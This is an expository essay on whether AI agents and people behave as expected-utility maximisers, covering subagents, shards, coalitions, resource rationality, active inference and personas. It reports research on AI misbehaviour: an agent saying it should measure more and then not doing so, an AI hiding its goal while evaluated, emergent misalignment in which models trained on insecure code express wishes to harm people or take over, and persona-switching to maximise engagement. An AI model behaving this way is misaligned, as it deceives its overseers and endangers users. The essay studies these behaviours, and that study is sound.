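In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, chosen from a set of three to five. It can measure each block any number of times, but the measurements are noisy. The researchers first had the model estimate block heights in a separate task and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it made similar errors while building. The score is the model's actual gain over random towers divided by the simulated gain. If random towers average 15 cm, simulated towers 17 cm and actual towers 16.5 cm, the score is 1.5/2 = 0.75. A model that measures poorly can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as the simulated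 ones.

Most of the models, tested in March and April 2025, fell short of 1 on at least some tasks. They all took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking any. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but didn't eliminate the shortfall. The models ranked similarly across tasks, so goal-directedness seems to be a fairly stable property of a model, at least in tasks involving blocks.

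This measure is more closely tied to expected utility than most. The return is a utility function that the experimenters fixed in advance, and a score of 1 means that the model does as well as an expected-return maximiser with the same abilities. A lower score is harder to interpret, because the model may be careless or may be trading the tower's height against something else it learned in training, such as finishing quickly. Everitt and colleagues point out that people and animals also weigh an explicit goal against background goals such as saving energy. An agent that maximised height minus a small penalty for each measurement would also score below 1.

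*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests how easily an agent is diverted from its goal. The agent coped well when researchers changed its environment without making the task harder, and when it had to achieve one goal to reach another. Harder tasks made its behaviour less goal-directed, and irrelevant cues that looked like goals could influence it. The influence of irrelevant cues is better evidence against a fixed utility function than failure on hard tasks, because an agent can try its best and still fail.

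Agents can also drift away from a goal during a long task. In 2025, Rauno Arike and colleagues gave language-model agents a goal and then put them under pressure to pursue competing goals. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or word fragments), but all the models drifted to some extent. As the record of earlier steps grew longer, the agents became more likely to continue patterns in it. A maximiser changes its plans when it learns something new, but its goal doesn't change just because a task is long.

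### The hot mess hypothesis

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, which he called the hot mess theory of intelligence. He argued that acting only to maximise a utility function is an extremely strong constraint, which becomes harder to satisfy as a system becomes more complex. To test the idea, he asked one group of people to rank animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group to rank them by coherence. Coherence included how well a single fixed utility function could explain an entity's behaviour. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

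Sohl-Dickstein's survey measures impressions. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* points out that he sent it to his friends, and argues that his conclusions are stronger than his evidence supports. More intelligent entities also do more things, so they may look less coherent only because their goals are harder to summarise.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for more objective evidence in the mistakes of language models. Sohl-Dickstein is one of the authors. They gave a model the same problem at least 30 times and divided its average error into two parts:

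Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

Suppose the right answer is 10 and we measure error by squared distance. A model that always answers 13 has an error of 9, all of it bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an error of 9, but its average answer is right, so the error is all variance and its error-incoherence is 1. A model that answers 10 half the time and 14 the other half averages 12. Its squared bias and variance are both 4, so its error-incoherence is 0.5. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the formula that works with probabilities.

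The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, though not every model on every test. Their clearest finding was that error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions often lead to longer reasoning, so they also compared different attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were less consistent. Giving models a larger reasoning allowance slightly reduced error-incoherence in most cases, and averaging several attempts reduced it much more.

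The effect of model size was mixed. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed about the same or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate, step by step, a simple program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks made smaller errors overall, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance. In their summary, Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, a much weaker claim than the original hypothesis.

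### Random errors and steady goals

The main objection is that a system can make random errors while pursuing a steady goal. In the programming tasks, each test of the model's code counts as 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails, and the target is 1. If a model passes a test 90% of the time, its error is 0.1, its squared bias is 0.01 and its variance is 0.09, so its error-incoherence is 0.9. A programmer who tried to pass the test every time and made a mistake once in ten attempts would get the same score.

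The forum writer RobertM argues in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026) that the measure also does not account for the size of the errors. A model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias has very high error-incoherence, although it almost always does what it aims to do. A commenter adds that random behaviour can be the best strategy, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who always makes the same move is easy to beat.

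Another commenter called the main result trivial because harder tasks lead to more mistakes, but more mistakes don't automatically raise error-incoherence. If the model's pass rate on the test fell from 90% to 60%, its error-incoherence would fall from 0.9 to 0.6. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a better alternative explanation, which is that a long chain of reasoning can make more answers look plausible than a short one can. Longer attempts at the same question may therefore end in more varied answers because of the question, whatever model is answering it.

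Sohl-Dickstein replied to RobertM that the measure concerns only what errors look like, and that an AI secretly pursuing its own goal would produce errors dominated by bias. If a model does go wrong, he would rather it went wrong differently each time, because its copies would then be less likely to pull in the same harmful direction. In a reply to another commenter, RobertM pointed out that an AI hiding its goal would look friendly while researchers were measuring it, so its remaining errors could be random. A co-author of the paper agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and the paper now uses "error-incoherence".

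A reply to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* points out that less consistent systems can also be dangerous, because a powerful agent can harm weaker but more coherent ones, as people do. The hot mess results are therefore more useful for predicting how current models will fail at long tasks than for judging whether a much more capable system would be safe.

Error-incoherence also does not test the four axioms. Someone who always makes Allais's paradoxical choices has no variance, yet no utility function over the prizes fits her choices. An expected-utility maximiser who sometimes presses the wrong button by accident could have an error-incoherence close to 1.

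## Models that divide the agent into parts

A language model's stated preferences predict its advice much better than they predict how hard it works, possibly because different parts of the system control advice and effort. Several theorists think that people and trained networks are generally divided in this way. They replace the single utility function with multiple parts that each affect the agent's behaviour, and call a part with its own preferences a subagent.

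### Committees with a veto

John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) models an agent as a committee that makes a change only if no member objects. Suppose John and David are sharing a pizza and get these utilities from three toppings:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If John and David have mushroom, they will swap it for pepperoni, which they both prefer. John vetoes any swap to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap away from it. So the pair keep anchovy if they already have it and refuse it if they don't.

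As with Thornley's Fabergé egg and wedding album, no utility function fits these choices. Anchovy would need the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, but the pair prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

A seller can't run a money pump on this committee. Every swap it accepts leaves each member at least as well off, so no series of swaps can end with the original pizza and less money. Wentworth points out that a committee like this can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as they contain no cycles. Each member ranks all the options, and the committee prefers B to A when B is better for every member. Two members are enough for the pizza preferences, though some preferences need many.

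The model also covers preferences that depend on the past. Wentworth's main example is a financial market in which every trader can refuse a trade. A series of trades changes which traders are rich, so the market's preferences may change even if prices return to where they started. He also imagines someone who prefers New York to Boston if she has come from Washington, and Boston to New York if she has come from Philadelphia. He represents her by splitting New York into two states, one for each route. But anyone who can split states freely can remove every cycle, just as redescribing the fruit removed the cycle among the apple, the banana and the cherry. The model therefore makes a definite prediction only if we say in advance which parts of the past matter.

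If one member values a mug at $3 and another values it at $5, a committee whose members can each veto a trade will buy the mug only for $3 or less and sell it only for $5 or more. People usually do ask more for a mug than they would pay for it, though loss aversion also explains this. Tak and colleagues found that language models' selling prices were lower than their buying prices, which would not happen in a committee with vetoes.

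*Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) provides more direct evidence of gaps in people's preferences. Its experiment tests whether participants' choices are consistent with broad classes of complete preferences, including many that violate expected utility. When participants' choices didn't fit expected utility, they often didn't fit these more flexible models either. Halevy and colleagues conclude that some participants could not rank the options and deliberately chose at random. People also choose at random deliberately when they are indifferent or want to hedge.

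Gaps in preferences can have causes other than subagents. For example, a person may be unable to rank two jobs because she knows too little about them. Wentworth agreed with a reader who suggested that the veto accounted for most of what the model explains. He guesses that each of a person's subagents can usually block decisions that touch on what it cares about, which would explain why many people refuse to put a price on a friendship. A veto describes temptation poorly, because when someone eats a third slice while wishing she wouldn't, the part of her that objects fails to stop her.

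The model as Wentworth presents it also leaves out uncertainty. The natural extension is a committee that accepts a gamble if it raises every member's expected utility, but this has an odd consequence. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Harvey Lederman discusses a puzzle about Mira, who loves marbles and matchsticks for very different reasons. Suppose one part of her counts marbles and another counts matchsticks, and she can have one of each for certain or toss a coin for either four marbles or four matchsticks. The toss gives her two of each on average, so both parts favour it. But she doesn't prefer either result to one of each, because she would have none of the other object. She would be choosing a gamble knowing that she won't prefer the result to what she gave up. Lederman develops a new theory of choice in response, and asks whether the puzzle shows that rational preferences have to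 be complete.

The committee can be tested as an as-if model of choices without risk, but the claim that people actually have such a committee inside them is mostly conjecture. Wentworth would bet that a complete map of a brain would show several optimisers negotiating with one another rather than a single optimiser, but nobody can test this yet.

### Contracts between members

Soares later persuaded Wentworth that the committee can do better. Wentworth and David Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) argues that the committee's members have a reason to give up some of their vetoes, and that doing so moves it towards a single utility function.

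Suppose that on half of all evenings John and David start with mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on the other half they start with anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. They refuse both swaps, so they eat mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time. John's average utility is 1.5 and David's is 2. If they sign a contract in which John agrees not to veto anchovy and David agrees not to veto pepperoni, they eat anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, and their averages rise to 2 and 2.5. As a pair, they also then have a complete ranking, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last.

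The contract needs adjusting if one swap is more common than the other. If John and David start with anchovy on three quarters of the evenings, the contract lowers David's average from 2.5 to 2.25, so he won't sign. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is a random contract, in which a single draw when they sign gives David only a one-third chance of losing his veto. His expected average is then 2.75, and John's rises from 1.25 to 1.5. If David keeps his veto after the draw, the pair will take either anchovy or pepperoni over mushroom and never swap between those two. Wentworth and Lorell count this as a utility function that gives anchovy and pepperoni the same value.

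Wentworth and Lorell argue that the same kind of contract is available whenever an agent prefers B to A and has no preference between C and either of them. If no such C exists, a utility function in their slightly loose sense already fits the agent's choices. An agent that keeps making such contracts should therefore become a utility maximiser. They describe this as an intuitive argument that someone else should make rigorous.

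The argument assumes that the members can bind themselves, expect the same offers, and agree on how to divide the gains. If David thinks that offers of pepperoni are common and John thinks they are rare, there may be no probability that suits both. The members also have to judge each swap by itself but plan ahead when they sign. Wentworth and Lorell admit that this is strange for a person. It makes more sense if the planning comes from something else, such as a designer, evolution or gradient descent.

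Thornley replied that the contract improves on a bad rule. An agent that compares whole plans in advance can accept anchovy on the way to pepperoni without completing its preferences, and an agent that can't see ahead won't know what it has missed, so it has no reason to change. This is a good reply to the claim that competent agents will complete their own preferences, but it doesn't rule out that training will complete them. If a network trained by reward kept refusing two swaps that together raised its score, gradient descent would tend to make it accept both. But this applies only to the kinds of swap that come up in training, and the grid-game agents trained to have gaps in their preferences show that a different reward can have the opposite effect.

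Markets offer a way to test the argument. If traders block one another as John and David do, a third party could earn a fee by arranging the contract. Wentworth and Lorell therefore ask economists who think that no single utility function describes a market why they haven't made a fortune arranging such contracts.

### Shards

The committee model treats its members as maximisers and doesn't explain where they come from. Turner and Pope's shard theory (2022) starts with learning. *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* (2024) quotes their claim that human values are "sets of contextually activated heuristics" rather than a complicated set of drives written into the genes.

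The main example is a baby who likes juice. When she tastes it, the reward strengthens whatever she has just done, such as grabbing the pouch in front of her. One day she happens to turn round, sees a pouch and drinks from it. This strengthens her tendency to turn round when she believes there is juice behind her. As she learns to predict more of what happens around her, the same reward strengthens simple plans for getting juice. The result is a juice shard, an influence on her decisions that is active when juice seems to be available. Other rewards build other shards, such as one for being near friendly adults.

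Turner and Pope describe active shards as bidding for plans. Suppose a baby's juice shard adds 3 to the plan of turning towards the juice pouch, and another shard adds 2 to the plan of turning towards her father. She turns towards the pouch. If her father starts to sing, the plan of turning towards him may get 4 instead, and she would turn to him. A baby who kept turning back and forth would get neither juice nor company, so reward also strengthens whatever makes her stick to one plan.

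Unlike expected-utility theory, shard theory allows the rate at which someone trades one thing for another to depend on where she is. Suppose a woman cares about dogs and diamonds. At the kennel, where her dog shard is strong, she will give up three diamonds for one extra walk with a dog. At the jeweller's, she will give up three walks for one diamond. If she starts with three diamonds and three walks and visits the kennel first, she leaves it with no diamonds and four walks. She then leaves the jeweller's with one diamond and one walk, two fewer of each than she started with.

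Many things people do seem to fit shard theory, but the theory is hard to test on them. When asked for falsifiable predictions, a defender said the theory was easiest to refute through its assumptions. It would fail if the brain didn't use reinforcement learning, or if evolution had built in most of our values as separate modules. The defender acknowledged that the theory rules out few values, because different histories of reward can produce almost any set of them. An experimenter would have to know a person's history in great detail to predict their shards.

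Critics have attacked the assumption about genes. Twin studies suggest that part of the variation in people's biases is inherited, which is hard to explain if values come from experience. Defenders reply that genes could make some shards more likely to form, without specifying them, by affecting how the brain is wired at birth or how fast it learns. That is possible, but it makes the theory even harder to refute.

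Trained networks are better subjects than people, since researchers can record every reward and change the activations. The usual example is the maze network that went for nearby cheese, though a shard-like description of one small network doesn't establish shard theory for large ones. The account of how shards develop also has a gap. Early shards are reflexes, such as going to a diamond whenever one is near, while mature shards have beliefs, make plans and negotiate with one another. One critic complained that this takes the old mystery of how a bundle of habits becomes a rational agent and moves it inside the head. Turner agreed that the gap was substantial.

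### Can shards add up to a maximiser?

As one critic of shard theory pointed out, influences that act only in certain contexts can still produce consistent choices. A driver thinks about petrol only when the gauge is low and about ice only when it is cold, but she may weigh money, time and safety against one another in the same way throughout. Training could also strengthen an influence that favours consistency, such as a habit of checking whether one is giving things away for nothing.

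The woman with the dogs and diamonds makes conflicting trade-offs. If she notices what she has lost, both of her shards have a reason to settle on one exchange rate, since she would then end up with more walks and more diamonds. Turner accepts this, and expects many kinds of shard-based mind to become something like expected-utility maximisers if they have enough time and can modify themselves. In an interview with Pope, Daniel Filan (2023) contrasted a ruthless, coherent optimiser with a mishmash of desires. These may therefore be two stages of the same system.

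But Turner thinks the shards would choose their utility function as a tool for getting more of what they already want, so they would reject any function they could see would lead to absurd results, such as a universe filled with tiny objects that barely count as dogs and diamonds. They would also have little reason to work out consistent trade-offs for situations they never expect to face. Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) describes how training might produce an AI that cares about diamonds, but he says he is not trying to produce a diamond maximiser. He considers it extremely hard and "anti-natural" to get an agent that settles, on reflection, on maximising one familiar quantity.

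One sceptic asked why the shards wouldn't adopt an explicit utility function that represented them all, since that would guard against conflicts they hadn't foreseen. Shards may also not be intelligent enough to spot a bad function, and competition with other AI systems might force them to choose one before they are ready. Even a function that served the AI's shards perfectly could be bad for people. These objections are reasonable, and shard theory lacks the detail to answer them. It doesn't specify how much a system will reflect or which shards will have the most influence when it does. People reflect a good deal and still leave many of their conflicts unresolved, but they may be a poor guide to AI systems because they can't edit their own brains.

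### Coalitions

Richard Ngo, who worked at OpenAI before becoming an independent researcher, wants a theory of agency that applies at every scale, from parts of a mind to whole societies. In his proposal, which he calls coalitional agency, an agent is a group of goals that cooperate because each is better achieved that way.

His earlier essay *Coalitional agency* starts from two tendencies. Agents tend to keep the goals they have, which he calls conservatism, and they tend to reorganise their goals into a simpler scheme, which he calls systematisation. For example, a child who has learned not to lie to her parents and not to cheat at games may come to see both as cases of being honest. The essay models the balance between the two by making three assumptions:

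- Each goal acts like a subagent that understands its situation and tries to preserve itself.
- The agent also has a higher-level goal of systematising its goals, which bargains with the others.
- Outside incentives don't dominate the agent's behaviour, but they affect each goal's bargaining power and how easily the goals can make binding agreements.

Unlike a maximiser's fixed utility function, a coalition's priorities can change as its members gain or lose bargaining power. In Ngo's model, each goal in the coalition protects its own interests, whereas a shard may be only a habit.

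Ngo thinks that expected utility handles long sequences of choices badly. The standard way to combine several utility functions is to add them with fixed weights. Suppose someone has 100 free evenings and two goals, making music and playing sport, and each goal gains 1 unit of utility from an evening spent on it. If music has a weight of 0.6 and sport 0.4, the weighted sum is highest when she plays music every evening. The sport goal gets nothing, however long the sequence, so if it acts like a subagent it has no reason to cooperate. A coalition of subagents would more likely divide the evenings, perhaps 60 to 40.

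A defender of expected utility can reply that the outcomes should be whole sequences of evenings. A utility function could then value a mixture more highly, for example by multiplying the number of musical evenings by the number of sporting ones. This works, but the evenings are no longer separate choices, and an observer would need to know how she had spent the earlier ones to predict the next.

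The conflict with expected utility is clearer when chance is involved. Suppose the parts of an agent that want music and sport have equal claims on a free evening, and the coalition is indifferent between the two activities. It may still strictly prefer to toss a coin, because that gives both parts a fair chance. The independence axiom implies that a toss between two equally good options can't be better than either, so no utility function over the two activities fits this preference. People do sometimes draw lots to be fair, though usually between different people.

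One reader predicted that a coalition that violates independence would be unstable, because its members could pick a leader at random and let the leader decide everything. The leader would have one utility function, so the coalition would become a maximiser. Ngo replied that this is very inefficient. If a dance class is worth 0.8 units to each goal, compromising on dance for all of the 100 evenings gives each goal 80 units, while a random leader gives each an even chance of 100 units, or 50 on average. He agreed that coalitions can collapse, as countries can fall into dictatorship, but said that such countries tend to be overtaken by others that avoid it.

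This shows why members would avoid a random leader, but it doesn't show that they would avoid a shared utility function. A maximiser that weights the members equally would also choose the dance class, which is worth 1.6 units in total, while each of the other activities is worth 1. A coalition differs from a maximiser only if it insists on fair shares or keeps renegotiating the weights. Ngo describes coalitional agency as a philosophical hypothesis that needs much more mathematics before it is a meaningful theory.

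### A formal model of coalitions

*Hierarchical Agency* argues that AI safety lacks a good mathematical description of agents made up of other agents. In such a description, the larger agent would be the same type of object as its parts, so the theory could apply again at the next level. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) offer a model with this property in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*.

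They treat each subagent i as a probability distribution Pᵢ over outcomes, and take its utility for an outcome o to be ln Pᵢ(o). They chose this because training on prediction pushes a language model to give high log-probabilities to real text. The whole agent is the distribution

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … / Z,

where the weights β add up to 1 and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the same as adding up the subagents' utilities with those weights and turning the totals into probabilities with the logit formula. A subagent benefits from joining if its expected utility is higher under P than under its own distribution.

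With only two outcomes, two subagents that disagree can't both benefit. If one gives A a probability of 60% and the other gives it 80%, combining them with equal weights gives A 71%. Both favour A, so the first gains because A is more likely than the 60% it assigned, and the second loses because A is less likely than the 80% it assigned. With three or more outcomes, both can gain. Suppose two subagents each give A 90%, but one gives B 7% and C 3% while the other gives B 3% and C 7%. Combined, they give A 90.8% and B and C 4.6% each. Each subagent's expected utility rises from −0.386 to −0.381, because they agree on A and each lowers the probability of the other's second choice. Lee and colleagues also prove that for some sets of subagents, no weights benefit all of them, and that the parts of a subagent can lose even when the subagent gains.

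They apply the model to reports that training a language model to be helpful can make a hostile character easier to bring out. If developers increase the weight of a helpful subagent without lowering the weights of subagents that agree with it, and keep the language model's overall behaviour almost unchanged, the weight of some opposed subagent must rise. This follows mainly from the restriction on overall behaviour, since something must cancel the change. Developers can avoid the result by letting the behaviour change more.

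The model is closer to expected-utility theory than Ngo's informal account is. The whole agent has a single utility function, the weighted sum, and chooses like a noisy maximiser of it. The model includes no bargaining or concern for fair shares, because the weights are given.

Another of the theorems shows that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be split into any number of distinct subagents. We could therefore divide a language model's output this way, much as we could give the twitching robot a utility function, but the division alone would not be evidence that the parts exist. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the parts need not correspond to any circuit or character inside a trained model. To test the theory, researchers would have to identify the parts independently, for example from a network's activations, then weaken one and check whether the probability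 of every outcome changes as the formula predicts.

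## Models based on prediction, personas and limited computation

An agent with no conflicting subagents may still choose inconsistently, because working out the best option can take more computation than it is worth. Some theorists therefore start from how much an agent can compute, and others from how it learned to predict the world.

### When thinking has a cost

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, model people as making the best use of limited time and mental effort. Out of all the strategies h that a particular brain can carry out, the resource-rational one is the strategy with the highest value of

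E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of h].

The formula subtracts the value of whatever else the person could have done with the time and effort used for thinking. If thinking takes no time or effort and the brain can do any calculation, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility.

*One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) describes a case where a shortcut works better than full calculation. Someone has 100 seconds to choose between two options as many times as she can. She earns $1 for each correct choice and nothing for a wrong one, and acting on a choice takes a second. Before choosing, she can imagine possible outcomes, and more likely outcomes come to mind more often. If imagining one outcome also takes a second, she should guess every time. Guessing earns her about $50, while imagining even one outcome before each choice leaves time for only 50 choices, so she would have to get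 every one right to earn as much.

Suppose now that imagining a case takes a tenth of a second, and that her problems range evenly from toss-ups to near certainties. If she goes with the majority of the cases she imagines, her average results are:

| Cases imagined per choice | Choices made | Share correct | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50% | $50 |
| 1 | 91 | 67% | $61 |
| 3 | 77 | 70% | $54 |
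| 9 | 53 | 73% | $38 |

However long she thought, she would be right only 75% of the time, so it is worth imagining one case but no more. If an option has a 70% chance of being right, this strategy picks it only 70% of the time. An observer who ignored the time spent thinking would call that a mistake, since a maximiser whose thinking took no time would always pick that option. Lieder and Griffiths report that people often do choose in proportion to the odds, and that they move towards always picking the better option as the payments rise.

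The approach has also predicted a shortcut that psychologists hadn't described. Lieder and colleagues wrote a program that derives the best strategy from assumptions about how much effort thinking takes. When the stakes are low and one outcome is much more likely than the others, the program's strategy is to check only what each gamble pays in that outcome and take the first one that pays enough. In a follow-up experiment, people used this shortcut for just that kind of problem. People aren't perfectly resource-rational, though. In planning tasks they achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between good decisions and time, and in simple perceptual tasks they tend to gather more evidence than they should.

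Resource rationality applies expected utility to the choice of a strategy for making decisions, instead of to the choice of an action. The best strategy is the one with the highest expected utility after subtracting a penalty for the computation it uses. The person usually doesn't do this maximising. Lieder and Griffiths think that evolution and learning have already found good strategies for most decisions, since solving the formula each time would use up the computation it is meant to save. A person then resembles the man with the 50% umbrella rule, which may be an excellent rule given how much effort thinking takes him. Evolution and learning have limits too, so even the choice of strategy is only approximately optimal.

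Under this theory, a shortcut that loses someone $2 per choice compared with careful calculation is still her best strategy if avoiding the calculation is worth more than $2 to her. A researcher who can set that value after seeing her choices can make almost any mistake look rational. In a published commentary on the article, Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs object that it doesn't limit what counts as a constraint, so theories of memory, attention and decision-making each use different ones. They would use a single constraint throughout, the amount of information a person can store or transmit.

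Lieder and Griffiths argue that the limits on computation are real properties of the brain, which researchers can measure, but they admit that measuring them is hard. Researchers can partly test an explanation based on these limits by changing the stakes. If a person keeps using a shortcut when it loses her $20 per choice, saving mental effort that she values at $3 can't be the reason. Mental effort also probably doesn't explain every anomaly in human choice, because the reluctance people show towards small bets is much weaker in similar-looking tasks without risk. Lieder and Griffiths concede that, at worst, their approach will supply only "slightly less unrealistic as-if explanations" than expected utility does.

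### Active inference

Active inference, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, treats acting as a kind of prediction. The agent has a model of how its observations arise, along with a probability distribution p* that gives high probability to the observations it prefers, such as a normal body temperature. It then picks the plan with the lowest expected free energy,

G = −E[ln p*(o)] − E[information gain],

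where o is what the agent will observe if it follows the plan. The first term is low when the plan leads to preferred observations. Information gain measures how much the observations will change the agent's beliefs about the world.

*Active Inference with People* (2026) points out that the preference term in this formula is an expected utility, with ln p*(o) as the utility function. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) adds that an agent without the information term would maximise expected utility, while an agent with only the information term would behave like a scientist choosing the most informative experiment.

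Suppose a tourist's p* assigns probability 0.9 to a good dinner and 0.1 to a bad one, so their utilities are −0.11 and −2.30. She knows that the café by her hotel serves a good dinner 80% of the time. Another café is either always good or always bad, with equal probability, and she would learn which from one dinner there. The familiar café has an expected utility of −0.54, and she would learn nothing by eating there. The new one has an expected utility of −1.20, but the information is worth ln 2 = 0.69, which raises the total to −0.51, so she tries the new café.

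A maximiser might also try the new café early in her holiday, because what she learned could improve her later dinners. On the last evening, when the information is no longer useful, a maximiser who cares only about dinners goes back to the familiar café, while the active-inference agent still tries the new one. We could assume that the maximiser also values discovery, but her utility would then depend on what she believed before dinner as well as on the dinner.

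Critics complain that active inference can fit any behaviour, and they have a point, since we can choose the preferred distribution p* in the formula to match the behaviour. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) calls this distribution the key component that defines how the agent behaves, and *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) notes that the theory doesn't determine a unique one. If p* gives a high probability to the sensation of twitching, the robot that constantly twitches fits active inference, just as it counted as a utility maximiser.

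Friston accepts much of this about the free energy principle, the general idea behind active inference. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, call the principle "(almost) tautological". They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which can be used to calculate a particular ball's path but not to learn how to throw a ball. They think a researcher makes a falsifiable claim only by committing to a specific model of a specific creature. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) mentions recent attempts to test active inference against other theories of cognition.

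Such a test has to distinguish the theory from similar ones. *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) examines which of the principle's predictions already follow from the broader hypothesis that the brain reasons by Bayes' rule. It finds that, when the results of actions are uncertain, an agent minimising expected free energy behaves differently from one that only seeks information, because it also favours predictable observations. The tourist's last evening would distinguish active inference from expected utility if the experimenter had estimated her p* from earlier choices.

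### Language models as casts of characters

A language model learns to predict text written by many people, and to do this well it has to predict what different people would write. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus proposed thinking of such a model as a simulator that can produce many characters, none of which is the model itself. Murray Shanahan and colleagues developed a similar view in 2023, using the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then asks questions about it. If the user regenerates the final answer several times, the chatbot may name a different object each time, always consistent with its earlier answers. This is because it never settled on one object, and it may not have settled on one character either.

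In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, extend this idea to assistants built from language models. They propose that a network learns many personas by learning to predict text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly interact with. They also discuss a stricter version, in which later training works like updating on evidence about who is speaking, but they think it is somewhat too strong.

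We can write the strict version as a mixture. If persona k has weight wₖ and would give an answer with probability Pₖ(answer), then

P(answer) = w₁P₁(answer) + w₂P₂(answer) + …

By Bayes' rule, each new piece of text multiplies every persona's weight by the probability that this persona would have produced it, and the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose a model has two personas with equal weights. When offered a sure sum or a gamble, the cautious persona takes the sure sum 90% of the time and the bold one takes it 10% of the time. In fresh conversations, the model takes the sure sum half the time and seems to have no preference. But once it has taken the sure sum in a conversation, the cautious persona's weight rises to 90%, and the model takes the sure sum 82% of the time in the next such choice. After two such answers, this rises to 89%, close to the cautious persona's 90%.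 Researchers who ask every question in a fresh conversation would miss this consistency. If personas are mixed in this way, training can also make a model more coherent without changing any persona's values. For example, if training gave the cautious persona 95% of the weight, the model would take the sure sum in 86% of fresh conversations.

The kind of incoherence can also help show whether a model is a mixture of maximisers. If every persona is a perfect maximiser but they rank the options differently, the model's most frequent answers in fresh conversations can form a cycle, as in Goldstein's example with four rankings. But those answers can't show Allais's pattern if the personas' weights are fixed. Each persona prefers the certain million in the first problem exactly when it prefers the 11% chance of a million in the second, so the model must choose these two options equally often. Cycles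 without Allais's pattern would therefore suggest a mixture of maximisers. If both appeared, the personas might have human attitudes to risk, as one would expect of characters learned from human writing, or the wording of the problems might have changed the weights.

### Evidence about personas

The persona view explains a result that Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They trained language models to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, and the models began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. A programmer who secretly adds security holes is more likely than most to be malicious. Suppose a malicious persona starts with 1% of the weight and writes insecure code half the time, while a helpful one does so 1% of the time. After one insecure answer the malicious persona's weight is 34%, and after two it is 96%. If the user asks for insecure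 code, both personas will write it, so the weights should hardly change. Other researchers did find that models didn't become broadly malicious when trained on the same code with prompts that asked for it.

Studies of network internals support this explanation. Miles Wang and colleagues could strengthen or weaken the malicious behaviour in GPT-4o by adjusting a pattern of activity inside the model. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters. Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' activations that corresponds to being an assistant. This direction existed before assistant training, when it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. Emotional conversations could move a model away from the assistant end, as we would expect if context changes the weights on different personas.

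An experiment with coin tosses is harder to reconcile with the strict version. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to toss a coin, then ask for a probability calculation if it lands heads or for help poisoning a city's water if it lands tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue it as the user. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference for the more pleasant task appeared across 50 versions of the message, but the network that Anthropic had trained further to produce the model usually gave each result a probability of about 50%.

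A neutral simulator should give a fair coin a one-half probability of landing heads, whatever the Assistant prefers. The Assistant's traits may have spread to the other characters, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own. Marks and colleagues think the result counts against treating trained models as pure predictors but doesn't settle which of these explanations is right. The result is also a problem for the maximiser model, because a maximiser's probabilities don't depend on its wishes, and an agent that relied on this forecast would bet heavily on heads and lose money.

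Marks and colleagues also consider whether something other than a persona could pursue goals. A model trained to keep users talking might learn to switch to whichever character each user finds most engaging, even if none of the characters cares about engagement. The choice of character would then depend on what earns reward instead of on who is likely to be speaking, and the system as a whole could be closer to a maximiser than any of its characters is.

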